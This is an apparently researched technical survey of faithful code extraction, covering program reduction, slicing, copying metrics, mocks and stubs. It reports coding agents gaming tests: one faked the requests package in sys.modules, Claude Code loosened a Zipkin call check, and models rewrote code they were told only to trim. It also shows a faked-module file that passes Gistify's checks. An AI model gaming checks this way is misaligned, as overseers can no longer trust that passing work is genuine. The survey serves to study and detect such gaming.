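| 1–2 | 2 | each half alone | all eight |
| 3–8 | 4 | each pair alone, then without 1–2, then without 3–4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 9–13 | 3 | each pair alone, then without 1–2, then without 5–6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
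| 14–15 | 2 | each pair alone | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 16–21 | 4 | each line alone, then without 1, then without 2 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 22–26 | 3 | each line alone, then without 1, then without 7 | 1, 8 |
| 27–28 | 2 | each line alone | 1, 8 |

Twelve of the 28 checks repeat earlier ones, so a tool that caches results can skip them. The final program is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single piece makes the check fail. A smaller program might still pass the check, but searching for the smallest one can take impractically long.

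The method works best under two assumptions, and the shop breaks both. The first, monotonicity, is that if a version fails the check, every smaller version made from it also fails. The shop is invalid without its `raise` line, but it works if the `if` above that line is removed too. The second, unambiguity, is that if two versions pass, the lines they have in common also pass. The shop's test passes without `return value`, or without `if rounding:` and its body. If all of these lines are removed, `gross` returns `None` and the test fails.

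### Why a tracer and a deletion loop are not enough

One way to reduce a program is to run a tracer, delete the lines that did not run, and use ddmin to remove any others that aren't needed. This nearly works on a program as simple as the shop, but it runs into several problems on real repositories.

The syntax problem is the easiest to solve. Reducers such as Perses use the language's grammar to delete whole statements or blocks, so they can remove an `if` together with its body.

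Dependencies between distant parts of a program are harder. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DRReduce*, give the example of a small Java program that prints "Hello World!" and also contains one useless function and several useless variables. Deleting the function breaks every call to it. An argument and the parameter that receives it have to go together, because the program won't compile if either is left alone. An advanced reducer called WDD made 81 attempts, of which the first 31 all failed, and cut the program from 71 tokens to 62. (Tokens here are names, numbers and symbols.)

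DRReduce reduced the program to 37 tokens in 26 attempts by repairing what each deletion broke. One repair replaces a call to a deleted function with the constant 1. This is fine for a bug report as long as the bug survives, but in an extracted file the constant would be an invented value.

Deletion also can't combine several files into one. If two modules each have a function called `load`, one function needs a new name, and every call to it has to change to match. `shop.rates.rate(country)` has to become `rate(country)`, and a parent class has to come before the classes that inherit from it. These steps are mechanical, but a tool has to get all of them right while changing as little as possible. Code that reads its own file name or module name may behave differently in the combined file.

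The last problem is that a deletion loop preserves only what the test checks. If it removes `if rounding:` and its body first, it ends with this version of `gross`:

```python
def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    return value
```

The test passes because 60.0 needs no rounding. The file has eight lines, one fewer than the faithful version. It would get full marks on all three of Gistify's measures, since every line comes from the original and every counted line runs. But `return value` never ran in the original shop, and for a net price of 9.99 the function now returns about 11.988 instead of the original 11.99.

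Running the tracer first prevents this result because the tracer removes `return value` at the start. It wouldn't help if the shop rounded the price on a separate line, `value = round(value, 2)`. That line runs, but the test would pass without it, so the loop would delete it. Someone who read the extracted file to learn how the shop computes prices would then get the wrong answer. A dynamic slice would keep the line because the price passed through it.

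A program that carefully combined tracing, dynamic slicing and file merging might therefore do well on Gistify's tests without a language model. Lee and colleagues did not report testing such a program, so it isn't known how well it would do.

### Models that slice programs

Several groups have trained or prompted models to do the slicing themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, require a slice to consist of statements from the original in their original order, with nothing changed. That is close to Gistify's copying rule. They trained a small model of about 0.8 billion parameters on slices from conventional static slicers, then compared it with others by exact match, the share of slices that are right in every detail:

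| Method | Java (%) | Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted without examples | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step | 14.00 | 13.00 |
| NS-slicer, an earlier trained model | 85.77 | 61.25 |
| CodeT5+, trained on slices only | 87.24 | 77.24 |
| SliceFormer | 92.20 | 83.15 |

SliceFormer starts with CodeT5+ and trains it on a million functions to learn where values come from and where they go. When the model writes a slice, the decoding software gives zero probability to any token absent from the original program, so the model can't introduce a new variable name. It could still arrange permitted tokens into a statement that was never in the program, but a further check compares the structure of the slice with that of the original and rejects many such statements.

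The gap between SliceFormer and GPT-5 probably overstates the difference in understanding. The trained models had seen tens of thousands of examples of which lines these particular slicers keep, and exact match counts any difference from the slicer's output as a failure. The programs were also short, averaging about 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python. Still, GPT-5 found only about 60 per cent of the dependencies even with step-by-step reasoning, against more than 90 per cent for SliceFormer, so the slicers' conventions can't explain the whole gap.

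Prompted models did much better in *SliceMate* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). One agent proposes a slice, a second looks for missing and superfluous statements, and a third repairs the slice using only code from the original. SliceMate was more accurate than both conventional and trained slicers on 2,200 hand-sliced Java and Python programs, some of them thousands of lines long. Its advantage was greatest on large, multi-file programs, which are the closest to Gistify's repositories. The two papers use different labels and programs, so comparing them doesn't show whether training or a better workflow matters more.

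### A model inside a deletion loop

*Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to shrink programs that trigger compiler bugs. The system, PROJ, first shrinks the program with Perses. An agent then studies what remains, states a reason for its next change and submits a new version. The harness, an ordinary program around the agent, checks every version and accepts only those that still trigger the bug. Afterwards, a second agent turns successful changes into reusable rules.

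PROJ's results were on average 39.0 per cent smaller than the best earlier tool's for C, 36.0 per cent for Rust and 38.9 per cent for JavaScript. For C, that tool was C-Reduce, which specialists had tuned for the language over many years. On one C program, though, PROJ left about 148 tokens, compared with 78 for C-Reduce. PROJ's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about five cents per program.

Much of this gain comes from rewriting. For one bug in the Clang compiler, PROJ replaced variables with their values, broke up a data structure and merged three global variables into a new variable, `t`. The program shrank from 109 tokens to 49. Gistify's copying rule forbids nearly all of these changes. If the harness checked only that the shop's test passes, it would also accept a version of `gross` that just returns 60.0, because that version is smaller and passes.

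The harness is still a useful model for faithful extraction because an ordinary program runs the check, and the agent can't persuade it to accept a bad result. A harness for Gistify could also require every line to come from the original code and, apart from syntax, to appear in the original trace. This would reject both the hard-coded price and the version of `gross` that never rounds.

### Predicting executed lines without running the code

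A programmer who can run the code can use a tracer to see which lines execute, and so has little reason to ask a model. In Gistify's default setting, the model isn't allowed to run the code, so it has to predict which lines will execute. Several benchmarks now test parts of this skill separately.

*RepoReasoner* (2026) works with whole repositories. In one task the model predicts a function's output, and in another it identifies, in order, the files that a run passes through. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other, since it may guess the output without following the path, or find all the right files and still miscalculate the output.

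*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which lines of a program will run. Its benchmark, DexBench, has 445 pairs of tasks built on Python programs of 10 to 78 lines. In each pair, the model must list the line numbers that a given input will execute, then change the input so that the program takes a branch it had missed. Among 13 models, those that did well on one task did not reliably do well on both. Larger models and those trained for reasoning were not always better. A model may therefore predict the executed lines correctly without fully understanding the conditions that caused them to run.

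Branches are a common source of mistakes in predicting which lines will run. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to fix 832 real Java bugs and predict which lines the failing tests would execute. Of 44 poor predictions they inspected by hand, 39 involved branches such as `if` and `switch`. Fixes tended to succeed more often when the predictions were better, but some passed the tests even though the model had misunderstood the program.

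*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) reports similar errors. It tests whether models can predict which functions call which, and checks their answers against real runs of Python, JavaScript and Java programs. A recurring error among the ten models tested was listing calls from branches that the program never took. A model that made the same mistake when extracting a file would keep code like pylint's unused search loop.

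Showing the model less code can help. Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an input that would reach a particular line in a function of about 30 lines. The model misjudged a running total, and the program took a different branch from the one the model had predicted. Only 9 of 100 inputs reached the line when GPT-4o saw the whole function, but all 100 did when it saw only a dynamic slice. This was a single function, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably need less help. The slice also contained `pass` wherever the tool had emptied a branch, so it would not have met Gistify's rule against added lines.

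## Copied lines and invented lines

A model could also write the shop's price calculation itself:

```python
RATES = {"uk": 20, "de": 19}

def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    tax = net * RATES[country] / 100
    return round(net + tax, 2)

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

The test passes, every line runs, and the file is three lines shorter than the faithful one and also works for German prices. But the two lines inside `gross` are new, so the file breaks Gistify's rule that every line must come from the original. Without that rule, any program that gives the right answer would be acceptable, and a model might not need to read much more than the test.

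### How the line existence rate works

Lee and colleagues measure copying with the line existence rate:

```
existence rate = Σ_b Σ_ℓ 1[ℓ in L_C(b)]  /  Σ_b |L(b)|
```

Here b stands for each block of the extracted file, such as a function or a class. `L(b)` is the set of lines in the block, ℓ is one of those lines, and `L_C(b)` is the set of lines in the matching block of the original. The bracket counts 1 if the line is there and 0 if it isn't. A program computes the rate as follows:

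1. Split both the extracted file and the original into blocks. A method sits inside its class, and lines outside any function or class form a top level of their own.
2. For each block in the extracted file, look for a block in the original with the same name and the same place in the hierarchy. If there is none, count all the block's lines as missing.
3. Tidy each line by evening out its spacing, removing any comment at the end, dropping module names from the front of function names, and splitting statements joined by semicolons.
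4. Compare the line with those in the matching block. For an `if`, compare the condition. For a definition, check each argument and each decorator (a line starting with `@` above it) separately. For an import, check each imported name.
5. Divide the number of lines found by the total, leaving out comments and blanks.

Four of the six lines in the rewritten shop have a match, so it scores 67 per cent.

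Matching by block stops a common line such as `return None` from counting as copied just because it occurs elsewhere in the repository. Dropping module names lets a model change `shop.rates.rate(country)` to `rate(country)` without losing credit.

### Wrong order, new names and missing lines

Small changes to the faithful nine-line file show what the rate detects:

| Change | Test passes? | Lines found | Rate |
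|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces and a comment at the end of a line | yes | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| `rate` renamed to `tax_rate` everywhere | yes | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| `value = ...` copied twice | yes | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| `value = ...` moved to the end of `gross` | no | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| `RATES = ...` left out | no | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The harmless renaming gets the lowest score because the original has no block named `tax_rate`. Both lines of `tax_rate` count as missing, and so does the line that calls it. This is fair if the model had no reason to rename the function. But every line of the function still counts as invented even if the model has to rename it because another module uses the same name.

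The last two files crash but still score 100 per cent because the formula checks only whether each line of the extracted file is in the original block. It doesn't account for the line's position or for lines that the model left out.

Execution fidelity catches both crashes, but it can miss a wrong order that the test doesn't reveal. Suppose the shop took off a discount and then added the delivery charge:

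```python
price = price * (1 - discount)
price = price + delivery
```

If the test uses free delivery, a model could swap these lines and the test would still pass. Customers who paid for delivery would then get the discount on the delivery charge too. The swapped version would still get full marks on all three of Gistify's measures.

The check has a similar gap for definitions. The program checks the arguments one by one, so it can't catch an argument that the model deleted. The header `class ConfigAttribute:` would therefore probably count as copied, even though it lost its parent class and made a flask file crash.

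*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) Separately scores the precision of a model's bug repairs, which is the share of its edits that were necessary, and their recall, which is the share of the bugs that it fixed. The line existence rate is a form of precision, and Gistify has no matching recall score. A grader could add one by listing the lines that the extracted file ought to contain and counting how many are there. The shop without `RATES` would then have a precision of 8 out of 8 and a recall of 8 out of 9. Checking the order as well would require comparing the two files as sequences, as diff tools do.

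### How much the models copied

These are the average line existence rates, in per cent, for runs with and without execution tools combined:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.9 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 56.8 | 48.3 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 69.6 |

At least three lines in ten had no match in the original, even in the best pairing. The models may not have invented all of these, since renamed functions and code moved out of its class also count as unmatched. The averages are still low for a task whose prompt forbids new lines. For comparison, the shop file with 60.0 written into it scores 75 per cent.

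Of two files that models wrote for the same pylint test, the successful one, with the unused search loop, scored 100 per cent. The other scored 28 per cent and crashed because it lacked an import. In the opening description of `discover_package_path`, the model called its function a "minimal version" and said that it matched the way the test used it. The function returned the path it received if that path was an existing folder, rather than searching for the package's folder. The model seems to have treated the request for a minimal file as permission to simplify the code, although the rules allow it only to delete.

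Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 copied well because it spent so many of its steps viewing files. The other models' figures don't support this. GPT-5 viewed files more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but copied less in two of the three set-ups.

More specific instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4's existence rate on the 50 pylint tests from 65.0 to 77.6 per cent. The instructions were to start at the test, read each definition it needed, and copy the code. No other kind of help did better than these instructions, including the true execution trace, which gave 75.1 per cent.

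The set-up without tools had the highest existence rate. In it, the model received all the relevant files but succeeded less often than the agents. Microsoft explains that having these files reduces the task to rearranging known snippets. The model still had to work out which lines belonged together, however. A smaller share of the copied lines ran, and Lee and colleagues found that the model often copied incomplete or incorrect lines.

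Models can reword code even when they are only asked to select lines. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small model that shortens code and other text for coding agents by deleting what the agents don't need. The larger model that produced its training examples sometimes reworded a comment, restructured a multi-line expression, or wrote out a shortened name in full, and the small model learned to do the same. A system could prevent such changes by having the model output only line numbers and having an ordinary program copy the lines.

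### Checking the measures against people

To test whether the two rates match what people mean by a faithful and a minimal file, Lee and colleagues showed three software and AI engineers 15 pairs of extracted files. The files in each pair were made by different models or agent set-ups. Lee and colleagues also gave the engineers information from the execution trace. The engineers chose the more faithful and the more minimal file in each pair, and Lee and colleagues compared these choices with the rankings from the two rates. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from guessing.

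| Quality | Measure | Kappa for each engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Line existence rate | 0.81, 0.71, 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Minimality | Line execution rate | 0.52, 0.72, 0.58 | 0.61 |

If guessing would give the same answer half the time, these averages correspond to agreement on about 13 and 12 of the 15 pairs, so the two measures differ by only about one pair. There is also no single standard for how high kappa should be. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, an article on medical statistics, notes that a kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement on a common scale, but describes a stricter scale by McHugh on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate.

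Choosing between two files is easier than judging one alone, especially if one is mostly copied and the other mostly new. The study supports using the existence rate to rank models, but it doesn't show that a file with a high rate is faithful. The engineers' instructions were also stricter than the algorithm in at least one way. They gave removing a parent class as an example of an unfaithful change, but the algorithm probably doesn't detect it.

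*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found closer agreement in a larger study of a different measure of faithfulness, edit distance. Edit distance counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of bug fixes, and edit distance matched their majority choice in 96.9 per cent of the cases they could decide, with a kappa of 0.94. It also registers missing and reordered code, but it has to be calculated against an original or a reference solution of roughly the same size. Gistify has no reference files, so someone would have to make them first.

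### Rewriting in bug fixes

In everyday programming, models also rewrite more than they need to. Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required.

Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average repair changed about a fifth of the function beyond what the fix required (0.195 on a scale where 1 is the whole function). Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt lowered this to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Every combination improved, but about two-thirds of the excess remained, so these results don't show that an instruction is enough. Claude Opus 4.7 made small repairs even without the instruction, while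 GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Opus.

Training can strengthen or weaken a model's habit of making unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair code. Its excess edits averaged 0.189 when they rewarded only correctness, and 0.050 when they also reduced the reward for each unnecessary change. Slightly more of the repairs worked with the second reward.

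*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also found that models can pass tests without making careful edits. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on about the same share of programs (76.1 and 75.7 per cent), but GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was only 39.7 per cent, against 71.8 per cent for Claude, although both were instructed to make minimal changes.

### Do agents reuse a repository's code?

When programmers add a feature, they normally call functions that the project already has. If an agent writes its own version of one of these functions, the project then has two pieces of code that do the same job, and someone who fixes a bug in one may miss the other.

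In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested this with 75 series of tasks in five established Python libraries. Each series has five turns. At every turn, the agent receives a description of new functions and writes them in a new file, which stays in the repository for later turns. The description never names the library functions that would help, but it lists the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourages the agent to use them. Hidden tests check the result.

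Each turn has a reference solution that calls certain existing functions. The reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent's code also calls. Four models from 2026, each in two agent set-ups, gave 3,000 turns in total:

| Model | Library functions reused (%) | Own earlier functions reused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8–75.7 | 84.2–86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6–62.8 | 67.0–71.1 |
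| GLM-5.3 | 55.3–56.1 | 71.7–73.7 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9–50.5 | 67.7–67.8 |

The agents read less of the library as they went on. They opened 83.6 per cent of the relevant library functions in the first turn and 35.4 per cent in the fifth. They almost always opened their own earlier functions, but their reuse of these functions fell from 83.9 per cent in the second turn to 69.1 per cent in the fifth. In one seaborn task, DeepSeek's model read all of a function it had written in the previous turn, then wrote the same logic again. Its new file and the reference solution both passed all ten tests, but the new file had 262 lines, while the reference solution called the old function and had 68.

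By the fifth turn, 50.8 per cent of the series contained at least one such duplicate, up from 13.8 per cent after the first. Ma and colleagues count a duplicate when the agent's code doesn't call a function but calls at least 80 per cent of the functions that function calls. This suggests repeated logic but doesn't prove it. The reuse rate also depends on one reference solution, so an agent that solved the task well in another way would score lower.

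In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in proposed changes to a single open-source project, crewAI. They scored each change by how closely any of its new functions resembled an existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Huang and colleagues expect people's duplicates to be mostly pasted copies and models' duplicates to do the same job with different code, which makes them harder for search tools to find.

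Ma and colleagues also varied what Qwen3.7-plus learned about its earlier work:

| Information given | Own functions reused (%) | Series with a duplicate by turn 5 (%) | Turns passing every test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 89.3 | 30.4 |
| List of functions with descriptions | 67.8 | 69.3 | 30.4 |
| Full source code | 29.2 | 94.7 | 27.7 |

Providing the full source code did not help, although in Gistify the model that received all the relevant files copied the most. Both results may occur because a model given source code tends to write similar code again, which is useful when the task is to copy but creates duplicates when the model could call the existing code. The source code and the list of functions were not tested under quite the same conditions, because only the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions.

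## Stubs, mocks and faked modules

A model could also replace the shop's `rate` function with a stand-in that returns the number the test needs. Programmers often do this when they write tests, for example so that testing a payment function doesn't charge a real bank card. Whether a stand-in is correct or a violation can therefore depend on who added it and what it replaces.

### Four terms

A stub returns prepared answers and does none of the real work:

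```python
def rate(country):
    return 20
```

A mock can return prepared answers too, but it also records how the program called it, so the test can check the calls afterwards. In a file that contains `gross`, a test could use one like this:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

rate = Mock(return_value=20)
assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
rate.assert_called_once_with("uk")
```

A fake really works, but more simply than the thing it replaces. If the shop kept its tax rates in a database, a test could keep them in a dictionary:

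```python
class FakeRates:
    def __init__(self):
        self.table = {}

    def save(self, country, percent):
        self.table[country] = percent

    def load(self, country):
        return self.table[country]
```

Monkey-patching means changing a module, class or object while the program runs, often to install one of these stand-ins:

```python
import shop.price

shop.price.rate = lambda country: 20
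```

The patch has to replace `rate` in `shop.price` because `price.py` has already imported `rate` into its own namespace. Patching `shop.rates.rate` after that import would not change any price.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that only a mock reveals. A payment function may contact the bank up to three times, but it should retry only after a timeout. The test's stub makes the first call time out and the second succeed. A faulty version then makes a third call. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so checking the result doesn't expose the fault, but the mock records three calls instead of two. Ning and colleagues use the term "mock assertion" for a check on these recorded calls.

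### Stand-ins that belong in the file

A mock in the original test is part of the behaviour to preserve, so the model has to copy it like any other line. One test from the requests library uses pytest's `monkeypatch` tool to point an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) at a temporary file of login details. Pytest restores the old setting when the test ends. In a file that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the model turned this test into a script that sets the variable directly and never restores it. This is harmless in a script that ends straight away, but in a file with several tests it could change the result of the next one.

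Some mocks name their target in a string, such as `"shop.price.rate"`. After extraction the function is in `concise`, so the string has to change too. Otherwise the test either stops with an error or, if the original package is still installed, patches a function that the extracted file never calls. Gistify's prompt allows the model to adjust imports in the test, which can reasonably be read to cover these strings. A grader that restores the original test has to make the same adjustment.

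Other tasks allow stand-ins for the program's own code. Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, describe SAILOR, a system that searches C and C++ programs for memory errors. It relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values, collects the conditions for reaching each line, and solves them to find an input that triggers a fault. A large program has far too many paths for this, so a language model first writes a "code slice", a C file with only the code that leads to one suspicious line. The model may simplify the rest in four ways:

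- Functions that the path doesn't need become stubs.
- Branches that lead elsewhere become `if(0)`, so they never run.
- A loop around the suspicious line runs once.
- Data structures keep only the fields that the slice uses. In one example, a structure with more than 40 fields shrinks to three.

If a stub's return value could affect whether the program reaches the suspicious line, that value must be unknown. The prompt gives `return -300` as an example of what not to write. In the shop example, a stub for `rate` would have to allow any tax rate, since one that returned 20 would limit the search to British prices. Errors in which a program uses memory after releasing it are an exception. The stub for the releasing function must call the real one, or the error would disappear.

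To check its results from the slice, SAILOR runs each input it finds on the unmodified program, and counts the finding as confirmed only if that program crashes in its own code. Symbolic execution reported 1,345 faults in ten projects, and 421 of them passed this check. Of the remaining 924, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues traced 19 to crashes inside the model's stubs, and the other 905 did not reproduce. Even a confirmed crash may differ from the predicted one. In the paper's main example, analysis of the slice predicted a write past the end of a buffer at line 2699, but the real program crashed reading memory at line 2286 of the same file.

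Gistify has no equivalent of this second stage. The extracted file is the end product, so someone who opens it to see how the shop finds its tax rates won't learn that from a stub.

### The faked requests package

Gistify forbids a model from replacing code it should copy, or outside libraries it should import, with stand-ins. If the shop downloaded its tax rates with the `requests` library, for example, a model would break this rule by defining its own `requests` class whose `get` method always returned 20.

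The case that Lee and colleagues document is slightly different, because there requests is the repository itself. The entry command was a test of `CaseInsensitiveDict`, a dictionary that ignores the difference between capital and small letters. The model did the following:

1. It created three empty modules in memory and named them `requests`, `requests.compat` and `requests.structures`.
2. It attached the few items that the test's imports needed, including `CaseInsensitiveDict`.
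3. It stored the modules in `sys.modules`, Python's registry of loaded modules.
4. It ended the file with a block that starts pytest on the original test file in the repository.

When Python imports a module, it checks `sys.modules` before searching the disk. When the test file imported from `requests.structures`, Python found the model's version in `sys.modules` and never looked for the real one. The test can pass because it checks how the dictionary behaves, not where it came from.

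Lee and colleagues call this an attempt to "cheat". The rule against stand-ins covers only external modules, but the file breaks several other rules. It adds new lines to build the package, and it omits the test, so it can't run without the repository. Lee and colleagues print only the end of the file, so the dictionary class may still be a faithful copy inside a fake package.

The trick works only when someone runs the file as a script. Under the entry command, pytest would skip the final block and find no test, and Lee and colleagues discuss the case among the files with a missing test function. A more careful version would get further:

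```python
import sys
import types

fake = types.ModuleType("shop.rates")
fake.rate = lambda country: 20
sys.modules["shop.rates"] = fake

from shop.rates import rate

def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    if rounding:
        return round(value, 2)

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

This file passes, even with the original test function restored. Its line execution rate is 100 per cent. Its line existence rate is 58 per cent, because seven of its twelve lines have a match in the original. That rate would not look unusual, since GPT-5 averaged 48.3 per cent in SWE-agent.

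An import error, where the file still imports the original package, is nearly the opposite violation. In a file extracted from flask, the model copied a command that lists a website's addresses but left `from flask import current_app` inside it. The code that runs is genuine, but it isn't in the file. Three versions of the shop show the difference:

| File | Test with `shop` installed | Test without `shop` | `gross(10, "de")` |
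|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful extracted file | passes | passes | 11.9 |
| File that imports `rate` from `shop` | passes | crashes | 11.9 |
| File with a faked `shop.rates` | passes | passes | 12.0 |

Removing the original package exposes the import but not the fake, and trying a German price exposes the fake but not the import.

### MockBench

Ning and colleagues built MockBench to measure how well models write stand-ins when the task asks for them. It has 165 tasks from open-source projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, they took a working set of tests, removed its mock objects, stubs and mock assertions, and asked a model to write them again. The Java tests came from an earlier benchmark, and the researchers raised the number of mock assertions in them from 61 to 126. They wrote the Python tests themselves.

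Six models worked alone, each giving a single answer. Three agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, could also run the tests and repair their work for up to five minutes per task. All three agents used the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, which was also one of the six. MockBench has three main measures:

- Executability is the share of tests that run and pass with the new parts in place.
- Behaviour fidelity is how closely the new parts match the reference. A program reduces each stub to five facts: the object, the method, the arguments, the kind of response and the value. All five must match. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall in one number.
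- Fault detection is the share of planted faults that the new tests catch. The faults are changes in how the tested function uses its dependencies, such as a repeated call, a wrong argument or two calls in the wrong order. The researchers kept only faults that the reference tests caught through their mock assertions and would otherwise have missed.

These are the Python results, in per cent, without the two older Qwen3-Coder models:

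| System | Tests passed | Stub F1 | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.1 | 72.1 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 73.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 93.6 | 68.9 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 86.5 | 64.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek | 79.2 | 49.4 | 89.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek | 96.0 | 49.0 | 69.9 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 82.8 | 50.1 | 81.9 |

The contrast is sharpest for mini-SWE-agent, which passed 95.95 per cent of the tests but had a stub F1 of only 49.00 per cent. The agents had the most difficulty with return values. On Python, their average F1 was 69.2 per cent for choosing which method to replace and 49.5 per cent for choosing what it should return.

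A test can often work with more than one stubbed return value, so an F1 of 49 per cent doesn't mean that half the stubs were wrong. In a task from the trading library TqSdk, the reference stub returned a series of realistic numbers with some missing values, while the agent's stub returned a series of ones. The test checked only the length of the series, so it passed with either stub. The agent's stub imitates the real function poorly, but it isn't clearly a mistake in that test.

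The agents also could not look up how the real dependencies behaved, because Ning and colleagues had removed them from the workspace to imitate projects where they are unavailable. These scores may therefore understate how well a model could imitate code it can see, as in Gistify, where it can read the whole repository.

### Agents and the same model alone

All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the fairest comparison is with that model working alone. Being able to run the tests helped most on Java, where the pass rate rose from 44.1 per cent to between 71.2 and 88.7 per cent. On Python, however, all three agents wrote stubs further from the reference than the model did on its own. They also reproduced only 37 to 47 per cent of the reference's mock assertions, compared with 72 per cent for the model on its own.

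Part of this gap could come from the choice of tasks, because the fidelity scores appear to cover only test suites that run. An agent that gets harder suites to run may therefore lower its own average. But Claude Code completed slightly fewer Python suites than DeepSeek alone and still had much lower fidelity, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole gap.

The agents did better than DeepSeek alone on some measures in a separate Java experiment, where the mocks and mock assertions stayed in place and only the stubs were missing. All three agents passed every test, against 61.0 per cent for DeepSeek alone, and their stubs returned the reference's values slightly more often. On the Java fault-detection measure, the agents scored 60.0 to 70.7 per cent and DeepSeek alone 68.9 per cent, with wide variation between runs. Ning and colleagues contrast the agents with GPT-5.5, which reached 90.8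 per cent, but that comparison mixes the effect of using an agent with the effect of using a different model.

Some agents made a failing test pass by weakening it. In a task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests between programs, the reference required exactly two calls to one method. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, and when that failed, it changed the check to "at least once". The test then passed, but it would also pass if the program made a third call. In a task from the database library MyBatis, the generated test left out a check that the program never calls a certain method, and it still passed after the researchers added the forbidden call.

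When Ning and colleagues raised the time limit from one minute to ten, the agents' average pass rate on Python rose from 5.5 to 91.4 per cent. The extra time did not improve their stub F1, which was 49.5 per cent at five minutes and 47.3 per cent at ten.

### Ten kinds of error

Ning and colleagues also sorted the errors in tests that ran successfully, using DeepSeek alone and the three agents. They found ten types in three groups:

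- Errors in mock objects: the test leaves a dependency unmocked, or uses a real object where the reference has a mock.
- Errors in stubs: a stub is missing, gives the same answer to inputs that should get different ones, or returns the wrong thing.
- Errors in mock assertions: a check is missing, or it ignores the arguments, the number of calls, their order, or whether the program waited for a call to finish.

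One test suite can contain several errors, so these percentages overlap. DeepSeek on its own most often made errors in the stubs, in 71 per cent of its faulty Java suites and 69 per cent of its faulty Python ones. The agents most often made errors in the mock assertions (67 per cent for Java and 82 per cent for Python), usually by leaving one out. This fits the Zipkin case, because a missing assertion can't make a test fail.

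The analysis is probably based on about 115 faulty suites, not the 660 failures described in the paper's abstract. The 660 is 165 tasks multiplied by four systems, and many of those suites had no faults. The published percentages fit groups of 7, 27, 16 and 65 suites, which add up to 115. If those group sizes are right, the 71 per cent for DeepSeek on Java is five suites out of seven. The agents' Python figure is the most reliable because it comes from the largest group.

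MockBench shows that a passing test is weak evidence that a stand-in behaves as its author intended. Its models were allowed to write every stand-in, so it doesn't measure cheating, but there is no reason to expect a passing test to be better evidence when a model writes a stand-in to avoid copying code.

### Checking for faked modules

A grader can look for stand-ins directly. The simplest way is to ask Python where each module came from:

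```python
import sys

for name, module in list(sys.modules.items()):
    spec = getattr(module, "__spec__", None)
    print(name, spec.origin if spec else "no record")
```

At the end of a normal test, most lines of this list show a file. The faked `shop.rates` has no record because no import created it. A mistaken import shows up as a path to the repository or to an installed copy of it. Many other tools depend on a package like requests, so it may already be installed, and running the extracted file in an empty folder may not expose the import.

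The check raises some false alarms. Modules built into Python have no file, the script that started the program often has no record, and a few genuine libraries create modules in memory. The check can also miss a fake, because the record is an ordinary attribute that a model could fill in, and because a class named `requests` never enters the registry.

A grader can also search the extracted file for code that writes to `sys.modules`, Python's registry of loaded modules. This search would wrongly flag the real requests library, which registers another library, urllib3, under a second name so that older programs keep working. Some tests also write to the registry to imitate a missing library, and the model has to copy those lines. The grader should therefore flag only writes that the original code doesn't contain. A text search will miss a write that goes through another variable. Comparing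 the registry before and after the run would find it, but ordinary imports change the registry too.

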